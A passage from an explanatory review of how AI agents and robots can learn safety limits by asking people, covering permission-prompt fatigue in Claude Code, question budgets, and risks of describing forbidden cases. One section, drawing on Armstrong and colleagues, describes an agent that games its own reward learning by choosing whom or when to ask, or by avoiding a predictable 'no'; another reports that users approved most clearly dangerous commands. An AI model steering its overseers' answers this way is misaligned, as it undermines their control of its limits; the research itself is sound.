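Suppose the assistant thinks a purchase has probability *p* of being forbidden. If a false permission again causes a loss of *a* and an over-restriction a loss of *b*, the expected loss is *p* × *a* from buying without asking and (1 − *p*) × *b* from refusing. A reliable answer avoids both losses, so it is worth the smaller of the two, which is the least the assistant could expect to lose without asking.

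For example, let p be 10% and let a wrongly refused purchase cause $5 of inconvenience. If the item is easy to return, a mistake might cost $2. The assistant's best guess is then to buy, which costs 20 cents on average, so a question is worth 20 cents. If the item is a non-refundable $900 flight, the best guess is to refuse, which costs $4.50 on average, so a question is worth $4.50. It would be worth the same if the flight cost $9,000, because a worse mistake makes a question more valuable only until refusing becomes the better guess. This assumes that refusing is safe, which it may not be for a car in fast traffic.

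Only 0.8% of the actions that today's agents take through software tools are irreversible, according to Latent Space's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human involved. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask before roughly one action in 125.

### Limits that differ or change

Thousands of households could share what their robots learn about how close to go to a staircase, so 599 observations would accumulate quickly, and ten questions spread across all the households would hardly bother anyone. A personal spending limit has to be learned from one household. If that household makes ten purchases a week, it needs more than a year to produce 599 receipts, but it can answer ten questions in one sitting.

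If the limit changes every year, the household never produces enough receipts under the same limit. Watching also detects increases better than decreases. If the limit rises from $600 to $800, a receipt for $700 will eventually show it. If it falls to $400 after a bad month, the later receipts will all be below $400, but they would fit the old limit too. The assistant might notice that there are no larger purchases, but perhaps the household just didn't need anything expensive. An occasional question about a price just below the assistant's current cut-off would show whether the limit had fallen.

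### Interruptions

The time it takes to answer is often a small part of what a question costs. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, studied robots that hand over control to a human supervisor when they need help. They define the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of times the supervisor has to switch to helping the robot, L is the time lost in switching there and back, and I is the time spent helping on each occasion. If a user needs five seconds to answer a question and loses 30 seconds of concentration, ten separate questions cost 350 seconds, of which 300 go on switching.

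Hoque and colleagues measured the effect on ten people, who supervised three simulated robots threading rings onto pegs. Between requests for help, the participants played a card-matching memory game. Each session lasted 350 time steps. The table compares three methods of deciding when a robot should request help.

| Method | Requests for help | Steps spent helping | Card pairs found | Robot tasks completed |
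|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

People had about 31% more free time with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger, but they found 58% more pairs. Longer unbroken stretches may explain why pairs increased more than free time, though ten participants are too few to be sure. The number of interruptions can't be the full explanation, because SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger and they found only about three fewer pairs.

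The participants also tried watching all three robots continuously and deciding for themselves when to step in. This left no time for the card game, and the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. A robot that never asks questions still takes up people's time if someone has to watch it.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

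This could mean that nearly all the prompts were about harmless commands, or that users had stopped reading them. Let d be the share of prompts that are about dangerous commands, r the share of those that users reject, and f the share of harmless commands that they reject. Then

rejection rate = d × r + (1 − d) × f.

If 3% of commands are dangerous, a 3% rejection rate could come from attentive users who reject every dangerous command. If 20% are dangerous, the same rate could come from inattentive users who reject only 15% of the dangerous ones. If none are dangerous, users are rejecting 3% of commands for other reasons, and none of the prompts was needed for safety.

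To measure r directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. If real users were as inattentive as the testers and rejected only dangerous commands, a 3% rejection rate would mean 22% of commands were dangerous, which is hard to believe. Either real users read more carefully or they often reject commands for reasons unrelated to danger.

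Both explanations of the high approval rate are probably partly right, because people who see needless prompts learn to stop reading them. Each question therefore makes later ones less likely to be read, an effect the break-even calculation left out. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. At the testers' rates, a user who sees all 1,000 prompts has about a 5% chance of catching it if it comes late in the session. If the agent could narrow the prompts down to 20 that included the dangerous one, the chance would be about 17%, which is still poor.

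People also respond to repeated prompts by switching them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of the February study, similarly reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have switched from approving each action to monitoring the work.

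In the same study, Claude Code also paused to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software vendor Cosmic. These figures don't show whether it asked about the right things, or whether people read its questions more carefully than permission prompts.

### Setting a budget for questions

Anthropic responded by asking users much less often. In August 2026, it began making the default a mode in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval if it can't make progress. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic was arguing for its own product and comparing the reviewer with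 people who were barely reading, but the gap is very large. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes.

ThriftyDAgger lets the supervisor set a budget for requests for help, such as 1% of time steps. The robot asks when a situation is unfamiliar or when it is likely to fail. It measures unfamiliarity by how much the actions chosen by several copies of its policy differ, and it measures the risk of failure with a network that estimates its chance of completing the task. It sets the threshold for each measure so that only 1% of the situations it has already been in exceed it.

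In a simulated test, the robot went over budget, asking for help on 1.15% of steps because of unfamiliarity and on 0.79% because of risk. After training, it succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help. Versions that used only one of the two measures succeeded in 49. Setting a budget this way makes the thresholds depend on what is normal for the robot, which is a drawback for safety. If the robot starts to spend much of its time in risky places, the thresholds rise, and it stops asking about situations it would once have asked about.

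KnowNo, a method by Ren and colleagues, sets a target success rate rather than a limit on the number of questions. A language model proposes several next steps and scores each one. For a target of 85%, the robot uses the labelled examples to find a threshold that the correct step reaches about 85% of the time. It keeps every option that scores above the threshold and asks only if more than one is left. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the user says "place the bowl in the microwave". If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot asks which bowl the user meant. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.05, it picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

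In an office kitchen, a real robot using KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of tasks and asked for help in 67%. With a simpler method, which kept adding options until their scores reached a fixed total, the robot had the same success rate but asked for help in 81%. Without asking any questions, it planned correctly in 62%. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in ordinary use should need to ask less often. With a less suitable language model, the success rate held, but the robot asked for help in 86% of tasks.

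The guarantee holds only if people answer accurately and new tasks resemble the labelled ones. It also counts all failures equally, so a metal bowl in the microwave is no worse than a misplaced apple. Guarding against rare disasters takes many hours of labelling. With 400 examples, the lowest failure rate the method can guarantee without asking every time is about 1 in 400. Guaranteeing 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 examples, or more than 37 hours of labelling at 13.5 seconds each.

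A question can also be worth asking even if the answer isn't fully reliable. The learner in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) estimates how useful an expert's answer will be before asking for it, while also learning how to correct the answers it receives. In principle, this could help with a user who consistently overstates their limit.

### Batches and general rules

Asking several questions at once interrupts the person less often, but the assistant can't use one answer to choose the next question. Asking about three evenly spaced prices at once cuts the remaining range to a quarter, so five batches of three narrow $1,000 to 98 cents, just as ten single questions do. If each interruption loses 30 seconds and each answer takes five, the batches take 225 seconds instead of 350. Getting the same result from a single batch would take 1,023 questions.

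Approving a plan is another way to batch decisions, since one answer covers many actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people give plans more thought, although many may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

The assistant can ask even fewer questions by asking about a general rule, such as "May I buy anything refundable under $500 without checking?" One answer could cover hundreds of purchases, but a mistake in the rule could be repeated just as often, and people find it hard to foresee everything a rule allows. Many Claude Code users have let the agent run any Python program, probably to avoid approving the same few scripts. Anthropic points out that such a rule practically allows every command, and its new mode ignores rules that broad. Before adopting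 a general rule, an assistant could ask about the most surprising case it covers: "That would include $450 of refundable concert tickets. Is that all right?"

### Asking less and less

A budget limits the number of questions but doesn't guarantee safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied whether an agent can gradually stop asking questions and still avoid irreparable mistakes. On each step, the agent faces a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never finds out how dangerous its own actions were, so it learns only from the mentor.

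To apply an answer to new situations, the agent needs some link between them. Let μ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action. Plaut and colleagues assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant K. In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now.

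They proved that this isn't enough by itself. In one example, a range of situations from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each. With K = 1, the wrong action never has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But if the agent takes a million steps and asks only 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Its chance of getting through all million steps is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe. In general, if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

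The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. A finite VC dimension is sufficient when situations are spread fairly smoothly. A finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, is sufficient even when situations arrive in any order. The agent keeps weights on the candidate policies and occasionally asks the mentor at random to update them, which keeps its mistakes rare. It also asks before taking any action that it has not seen the mentor take in a similar situation. Its mistakes are therefore actions the mentor took in similar situations, so they add little danger.

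Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improved the bounds and showed that such an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. Over T steps, the share on which it asks is on the order of

T^(−1/(2n+2)).

The total added risk of catastrophe shrinks at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. The table shows the formula's values with all constants ignored.

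| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Increase in steps needed to halve the share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

With ten numbers, the agent would hardly become independent in any realistic time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that starting with recorded data could help, because the agent wouldn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

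For limits on a single quantity, the 2024 paper gives a simpler algorithm that divides the range into small intervals and asks one question the first time each interval comes up. If an interval comes up often, the algorithm splits it and asks again. For a single cut-off with K = 1, it could keep the added risk below 4% over a million steps with at most 50,000 questions. The purchasing assistant needed ten because it could rely on there being only one cut-off and could ask about prices that hadn't come up. Plaut and colleagues' agent assumes much less about the limit and asks only about the situation it is in.

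Plaut and colleagues' assumption about similar situations suits a spending limit better than a staircase, where a centimetre can separate a safe position from a fall. They discuss a similar case where the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 millimetres. They answer that a better description would treat spots on either side of that line as very different. But if nobody has told the agent where the line is, finding such a description is much the same problem as learning the limit. They argue that the agent only has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, which is easier but still unsolved. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because they also proved that even a simple class of policies isn't enough without one.

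The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor misses most dangerous commands, an agent that learns from them may end up almost as safe as they are and still be unsafe. A mentor who has to show what they would do may stay more alert than a user who only has to click "approve", but both papers assume the mentor's policy stays the same however many questions the agent asks.

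## Risks of describing dangerous scenarios

A learner that splits its candidate rules evenly should expect about half of the answers to be "no", so about half of its questions will describe forbidden cases. Of the ten questions that locate the spending limit by halving, five are about sums the user would forbid: $750, $625, $609.38, $601.56 and $600.59. Reading those numbers harms nobody, but if the limit is on how graphically a writing assistant may depict violence, somebody has to read the passages that go too far. Descriptions of self-harm or weapons could themselves do damage.

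### Trying, requesting and describing

Suppose a kitchen robot doesn't know whether it may carry a pan of hot oil past a toddler. It could do so and watch how the parents react, which puts the child in danger. It could also stop, still holding the pan, and ask permission. That is safe until somebody answers. But a distracted parent may say yes by mistake, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did, and the robot will then immediately carry the oil past the child.

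The robot could also ask about a hypothetical case when the kitchen is empty. A parent who answers carelessly then has time to reconsider. The remaining dangers come from the description, which may affect the person who answers, help another reader cause harm, or be worded to get a particular answer.

### Suggestive questions

In an experiment published in 2001, Gavan Fitzsimons and Baba Shiv studied the kind of question used in push polls, which spread a rumour by asking voters how they would react if it were true. Stanford GSB's *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* (2011) reports that such questions reduced the share of participants who voted for the targeted candidate. In a later experiment, Shiv and other researchers gave prospective jurors a questionnaire that asked some of them how finding out that the defendant was a gang member would affect them. Although the questionnaire told them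 not to draw conclusions about the case, those jurors gave more guilty verdicts and harsher sentences on paper.

Shiv's explanation is that the question brings a stereotype to mind, and people respond to its content even when they know the situation is hypothetical. A different kind of warning may work better. *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004) found that people adjusted for a question's influence if they saw it as an attempt to persuade them and had enough attention to spare.

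A purchasing assistant could have the same effect by accident. If it asks "May I buy from this shop if it turns out to sell fakes?", the user may start to distrust an honest shop. The assistant could avoid this by asking about an unnamed "shop with some bad reviews", but the answer would be less informative because the user might make an exception for a shop they have known for years.

### Does asking about a vice encourage it?

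Asking people whether they will do something can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests with about 55,000 participants. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after a correction for unpublished studies. At 0.15, somebody who was asked has about a 54% chance of doing more of the behaviour than somebody who wasn't.

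Most of those tests were about things like exercise, shopping and giving blood. For safety, questions about harmful behavior are more worrying. In 2006, Williams, Block and Fitzsimons asked 85 students how likely they were to use illegal drugs in the next two months, and asked 82 others about exercise instead. The students asked about drugs later reported using them 2.8 times on average, compared with about once in the other group.

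Schneider, Tahk and Krosnick (2007), in *Reconsidering the impact of behavior prediction questions on illegal drug use*, obtained the data and found that the calculations contained errors and that a few extreme answers had produced the difference. Their table shows that 27% of each group had used drugs at all. Four heavy users in the first group account for 150 of its 238 reported uses, and without them its average is about the same as the other group's.

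The original researchers stood by their warning and pointed to three further experiments. In one, students asked about skipping class missed 3.78 classes that term, compared with 2.95 for the other students. In *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies*, Wilding, Conner and colleagues also found an increase in unhealthy snacking, among 302 participants.

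Across 18 tests of risky or undesirable behaviour, however, Wood and colleagues found a non-significant average effect of −0.05, and results varied a lot between studies. In a commentary on that meta-analysis, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) reanalysed a set of randomised trials and found an effect of 0.004 for risky behaviour, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.15. They also cite two large trials, on cancer screening and organ donation, where asking made no difference even to desirable behaviour. Asking therefore probably has no large general effect on risky or undesirable behaviour, but a small one is possible, especially among people who already like the behaviour.

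The evidence about suicide is more reassuring. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) ("iatrogenic" means caused by examination or treatment) pooled the research on whether asking people about suicide harms them and found no significant effect. *Asking Preadolescents About Suicide Is Not Associated With Increased Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) found that repeated screening did not increase suicidal thoughts in preteens either.

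These screening studies all asked people about themselves. A system learning what a chatbot may say about self-harm would instead show people borderline passages, perhaps dozens, and the studies are only weak evidence that this is safe. They do suggest that mentioning the subject isn't the dangerous part, so a designer should worry more about how detailed the passages are and who has to read them.

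### Harm to reviewers

The closest existing job is content moderation. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) notes that moderators have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, including intrusive memories of what they saw. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder. A single case can't show how common the disorder is, and moderators' own reports can't separate the effect of the images from that of the pace. However, police and social workers exposed to other people's suffering have similar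 problems.

A learner that asks questions needs far fewer verdicts than a social network does. Under Eisenberg's assumptions, it could find a single cut-off with 11 questions, while a learner using random labelled cases needed about 750. If 2% of the random cases were disturbing, the person reviewing them would see about 15 disturbing cases, while the person answering questions would see at most 11. Choosing the cases can therefore reduce total exposure. But it also concentrates the disturbing material, because a moderator's queue includes plenty of spam, while a learner asks mostly about cases near the limit. Limits on violent or sexual content depend on many features, so a realistic learner would need many more than 11 answers.

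Repeated exposure to disturbing material may also change reviewers' verdicts. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which compares moderators with people hired to provoke AI systems into harmful behaviour, cites research suggesting that moderators become desensitised over time. A desensitised reviewer may permit passages they would once have rejected, and the learner could wrongly treat this as a change in the limit. It could check by repeating some of the early questions, but this would expose the reviewer to more disturbing material.

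Blurring or otherwise altering an image may protect the reviewer, but it can also hide details the reviewer needs to judge it. The contractors who judged Rahtz and colleagues' blurred clips had this problem.

Another option is to use trained reviewers, who can have shorter shifts and psychological support. The learner then learns the reviewers' limits, which may differ from its users'. In Aroyo and colleagues' chatbot study, the safety expert's judgments differed from those of ordinary raters.

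### What a list of verdicts gives away

A thief who got into the household's account and found the assistant's ten questions and their answers would know that purchases of $599 go through without anyone being consulted. Two of the answers, yes to $599.61 and no to $600.59, are enough to show this. A good query set is a short list of the cases that best show where a limit lies, so it helps people who want to stay just inside the limit as well as the learner.

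With more dangerous subjects, the verdicts can also confirm a guess, and the more exactly a learner finds the line, the more its records reveal. Suppose one of 100 proposals on a topic is dangerous, and someone wants to know which. If experts forbid only that one, their verdict identifies it. If they forbid 20, including the dangerous one, each forbidden proposal has only a 5% chance of being dangerous, up from 1%. If they forbid the whole topic, the verdicts don't show which proposal is dangerous.

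A list of proposals that experts have judged dangerous adds the most risk where that judgment is hard to get and would save someone many failed attempts. In many other subjects, people who intend harm can often find the same information elsewhere, and knowing that a proposal is dangerous is a long way from being able to carry it out. How often people misuse such lists is difficult to measure, since they would have good reason to hide it.

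The assistant could delete its questions and the user's answers, and keep only the final cut-off of $599.61. But if the user later rejected $300 of gift cards, the assistant would have no earlier answers to help it work out a better rule, or to compare with a new answer that looked like a mistake. Letting only a few people read the records would preserve this information, but fewer people could then check the assistant's work.

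Neither precaution helps if outsiders can test the finished system freely. They can find the spending limit in ten attempts by halving the range each time, as the assistant did with its ten questions. To prevent this, the system would have to limit their attempts or detect the pattern.

### Choosing whom to ask

So far, the learner has chosen its questions only to find the limit, but an assistant rewarded for completed purchases also has an incentive to ask questions whose answers would let it buy more. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose banking, which pays better, by asking the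 mother.

Armstrong and colleagues built this into a small grid. The agent gets 10 points for collecting money if it should be a banker, or 1 point for collecting a stethoscope if it should be a doctor, and it loses 0.1 points for every step. The father is nearer than the mother. If the agent asks nobody, it counts each career as 50% likely to be right. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

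| What the parents would say | What the agent learns to do | Score it expects | Real score | Real score with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
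| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for a safety limit, because the agent can predict an unfavorable answer and avoid asking. A learner that treats everything unknown as forbidden, as Zhang and colleagues' robot does, gains nothing by not asking. It can still gain by choosing whom to ask, or when. For example, if a user would refuse a $640 purchase four times out of five, an assistant that asks on five different days and stops at the first yes has a 67% chance of getting one, assuming the answers are independent.

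It couldn't do this if it took every answer into account. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's choices can't change what it expects to learn on average. For a single yes-or-no limit, this means that

Σ P(answer | question) × P(permitted | answer)

comes to the same total for every question the agent could ask. A learner that correctly treats answers as evidence about a fixed fact has this property, because a "yes" from someone who always says yes tells it nothing.

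The average isn't enough, though. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, but now it only has to lose, which is much easier. To prevent this, the researchers require the goal to depend only on facts the agent can't influence, a stronger property they call uninfluenceable. If a question changes what the user wants, as the push-poll experiments suggest it can, the agent has influenced the limit, so the limit doesn't meet this requirement.

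Their fix is to define the goal as what the agent would have learned by following a fixed procedure, which in the grid is to go straight to the mother. The agent in the first row can then take the money without asking, since it already knows what she would have said. For the purchasing assistant, the limit could be whatever the user would have answered if someone other than the assistant had chosen the question's wording and timing.

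These agents acted in a 12-square world and knew how likely each answer was. Real assistants know less, but one that has talked to the same user for a year could probably predict when they are in a generous mood. The fix also has a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify the learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, yet a household has to be able to change its spending limit. One compromise would be to let the user lower the limit at any time, but let the assistant ask about raising it only once a year, in fixed wording. The assistant would then be slow to notice when the household became richer.

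### Fewer questions about forbidden cases

A learner can also limit how many forbidden cases it describes. Take a spending limit that is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $1,023. If the learner asks t questions and at most k of the answers may be "no", it can distinguish at most

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k)

limits, where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the t questions. This gives the number of questions needed in the worst case:

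| Most forbidden cases described | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 1 | 1,023 |

Lowering the maximum number of forbidden cases the learner can ask about from ten to five takes only one extra question. If the maximum is two, the learner starts at $45, then goes up by $44, $43 and so on until it hears a "no". Then it returns to the last permitted sum and goes up a dollar at a time. This method also keeps the forbidden cases mild, because none is more than $45 over the limit, while halving the range starts at $512 even if the limit is $20. For a limit on violent writing, the reviewer would read passages that go slightly too far but no extreme ones.

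The learner can describe fewer forbidden cases if it accepts a less precise estimate of the limit. By raising the amount in equal steps, it can find the limit to within about $93 with ten questions, only one of which describes a forbidden case. It may then rule out up to $93 of permitted spending.

Asking about features one at a time avoids describing complete scenes. A novelist's assistant could ask whether it may describe injuries and whether it may include real people. The novelist might say yes to both and still object to a description of a real person's injuries. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, so 20 questions about single features leave many combinations unsettled. A cautious learner has to forbid those combinations or ask about them separately.

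### Leaving a line unexplored

Sometimes the exact limit isn't worth finding. To learn which medicines it may give a child and in what doses, a household robot would have to ask about many amounts near the dangerous ones, and a single wrong answer could be fatal. If the robot instead followed a rule never to give a child medicine, the parents would have to do it themselves. If this costs them $2 of time per dose, and a fatal mistake is counted as a $10 million loss, learning the limit is worthwhile only if the chance of such a mistake is below 1 in 5 million per dose. To guarantee a failure rate that low, a method like KnowNo would need about 5 million labelled examples.

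A fixed prohibition also has borderline cases, but they can be much safer to discuss. A robot with a rule about medicine, for example, would need to know whether sun cream and vitamin tablets count as medicine, and answering that harms nobody. A designer can look for a prohibition whose borderline cases are harmless, even if it also forbids many acceptable actions.

The same approach would work badly for a chatbot that talks to people about suicide. Refusing to discuss the subject at all would turn away people looking for help, and the screening studies give little reason to think that raising it is harmful in itself. The designer therefore has good reason to look for the safety limit, using trained reviewers and as few detailed descriptions as possible.

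## Experiments that compare or combine the two

A clean comparison of asking and watching would use the same people and the same limit, give the learner that asks and the learner that watches equal amounts of those people's time, and count how often each broke the limit afterwards. Few experiments come close to this. Most replace the people with a program that is given the limit, which leaves out fatigue and confusion, and many count the answers but not the effort needed to give them. These experiments can still measure what one kind of evidence adds when everything else is held fixed.

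### Pushing a box around a rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) compares several kinds of feedback on the same two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot pushes a box across a 15×15 grid as fast as it can. Pushing the box over one kind of surface does severe damage (a penalty of 10), and over another, mild damage (5). In the second, a car that drives fast through a puddle splashes water, which is worse if a pedestrian is nearby. The robot starts with no information about the damage and learns to predict the penalty for each action. It then looks for the least harmful plan that isn't too much slower than the quickest one.

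| Feedback | What the teacher does | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | States the exact penalty for an action the robot picks at random | The action has that penalty |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action the robot picks at random | A rejected action has a fixed penalty |
| Corrections | Watches the robot and stops it to name a better action | Every other action in that situation is harmful |
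| Demonstrations | Does the whole task | Wherever the robot's own plan differs, the plan is harmful |

With a program as the teacher, corrections needed the fewest samples, and random questions or strict approval greatly reduced the damage after 500 samples. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but they didn't always reduce the damage to the minimum, even as the budget grew towards 7,000 samples. From demonstrations, the robot learned nothing about places the demonstrator hadn't visited, and it saw too few examples of harm.

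This result is weaker evidence for asking than it looks, because the robot interpreted the demonstrations crudely. If two routes both avoid the rug, and the demonstrator goes left where the robot would have gone right, the robot infers that going right is harmful. Inverse constraint learning wouldn't infer this, because it infers a limit only when the demonstrator has passed up a better option.

The experiment also understated the value of asking questions, because the robot picked them at random and the answers were therefore just random labelled cases. In the box task, the robot's predictions depended on only two features: whether it was pushing the box, and which of three surfaces it was on. That gives six combinations, before counting the moves available in each. Most of the 500 answers must therefore have repeated something the robot could already have worked out, and a learner that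 chose its questions deliberately would have needed far fewer.

When every route did some damage, strict approval did worse than other methods. A robot that gets only yes-or-no answers can't tell whether to choose the mild or the severe option if the answer to both is "no". Demonstrations did as well as the other methods here, probably because the demonstrator had already picked the less harmful route.

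Corrections needed the fewest samples, but someone has to watch the robot the whole time to give them, which Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge may be infeasible. They also propose having the person move the rug, which involves no learning.

### Asking about unfamiliar behaviour

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, a method that trains an agent in a simulator and lets it choose what to ask about. After each round of practice, the agent shows an evaluator the runs that contain enough situations the evaluator has never seen. The evaluator divides each run into segments and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The agent gradually stops asking as its behaviour becomes familiar, without a preset schedule.

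The learner gives every situation in a segment the verdict on the whole segment. If a situation has appeared g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, the learner permits it when

g / (g + b) ≥ 1/2.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, a forbidden situation never appears in a safe segment, so g is zero and the learner forbids it. The learner also wrongly forbids a permitted situation that has appeared in 30 safe segments and 40 unsafe ones. Once it has evidence about every situation, it therefore errs only by forbidding permitted ones. Shorter segments reduce these errors but require more verdicts.

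The evaluator was a script with access to the true limit. The table shows how much work it did.

| Task | Runs shown | Verdicts per run | Total verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle without crossing a boundary | 890 | 1 | 890 | Violations on 1.9% of steps |
| Run under a speed limit | 4,113 | 1 | 4,113 | Violations on 0.06% of steps |
| Change lanes on a highway | 3,511 | 100 | 351,000 | About as safe as an agent that knew the limit |
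| Reach a goal among obstacles | 7,892 | 1,000 | 7.9 million | Cost of 35, with 40 allowed |

At one second per verdict, the last task would take a person about 2,190 hours. A person could instead mark whole stretches of a video, as Rahtz and colleagues' contractors did with their curves, but would still have to watch nearly 8,000 runs. A count of "runs shown" does not reflect this difference between the tasks.

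Chirra and colleagues tested the choice of questions by itself by changing only how their method selected runs. Their rule led to about 1,950 questions, so they gave each alternative 2,000. Picking the runs the learner was least certain about worked better than picking at random, and picking unfamiliar runs worked better still. They used only three random seeds per method, so the order is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

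The comparison with other training methods is harder to interpret. Two baselines received a verdict on every run, roughly ten times as many as RLSF, and still did worse overall. On the circling task, they broke the limit on 11% and 35% of steps. But they learned from the verdicts differently, by imitating good runs and avoiding bad ones, so it is hard to tell how much the selection of questions helped. On the running task, one baseline had no violations but earned about an eighth of RLSF's reward.

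All of these questions were about things the agent had already done. The untrained driving agent was so dangerous that nearly every long segment would have contained a violation, so the evaluator had to judge single steps. An agent that asks only after acting needs a simulator in which crashing is harmless. ReQueST avoids this problem by asking about imagined behaviour.

An agent that learns from its own runs also corrects excess permissiveness more easily than excess caution. It will probably do what it wrongly permits, and the evaluator can then correct it, but it avoids what it wrongly forbids and so never collects the evidence that would correct the error. When Chirra and colleagues let the agent keep only its recent feedback, it became too cautious, and they suspect this loop was part of the reason.

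One result favours verdicts over demonstrations. The researchers used the limit they had learned with a simple robot that turns and moves on a flat surface to train a four-legged robot, without asking any new questions. On the circling task, the four-legged robot broke the true limit on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for one trained on the true limit, though it earned about a quarter less reward. Qadri and colleagues found that limits learned from demonstrations tend to include the demonstrator's stopping distance. A limit learned from verdicts on the robot's position can leave that distance out, provided that the learner ignores information about the robot's own body, as it did here.

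### Nudging a robot away from danger

A person who can't say exactly where a limit lies may still know which way the robot should move. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* uses the direction of a correction and ignores its strength. If a drone is heading for the top edge of a gate and the user presses "down", the drone keeps only the candidate limits under which moving down would have improved its plan.

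To score a plan, the method combines the cost J of doing the task with a penalty that grows as the plan approaches a candidate limit:

B(plan, θ) = J(plan) − γ ln(−g(plan, θ)).

Here θ is a list of unknown weights that define the limit, g is negative inside the limit and zero on it, and γ controls how cautious the robot is. If the user pushes in direction a, the robot keeps θ only when a small step in that direction would not raise B, which means that

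−a · ∇B(plan, θ) ≥ 0.

If the robot always acts on a central point of the remaining set, each correction removes at least 1/r of that set, where r is the number of unknown weights. With two weights, each correction removes at least half the set, as much as a perfect yes-or-no question would, but the guaranteed share falls to 5% with 20 weights.

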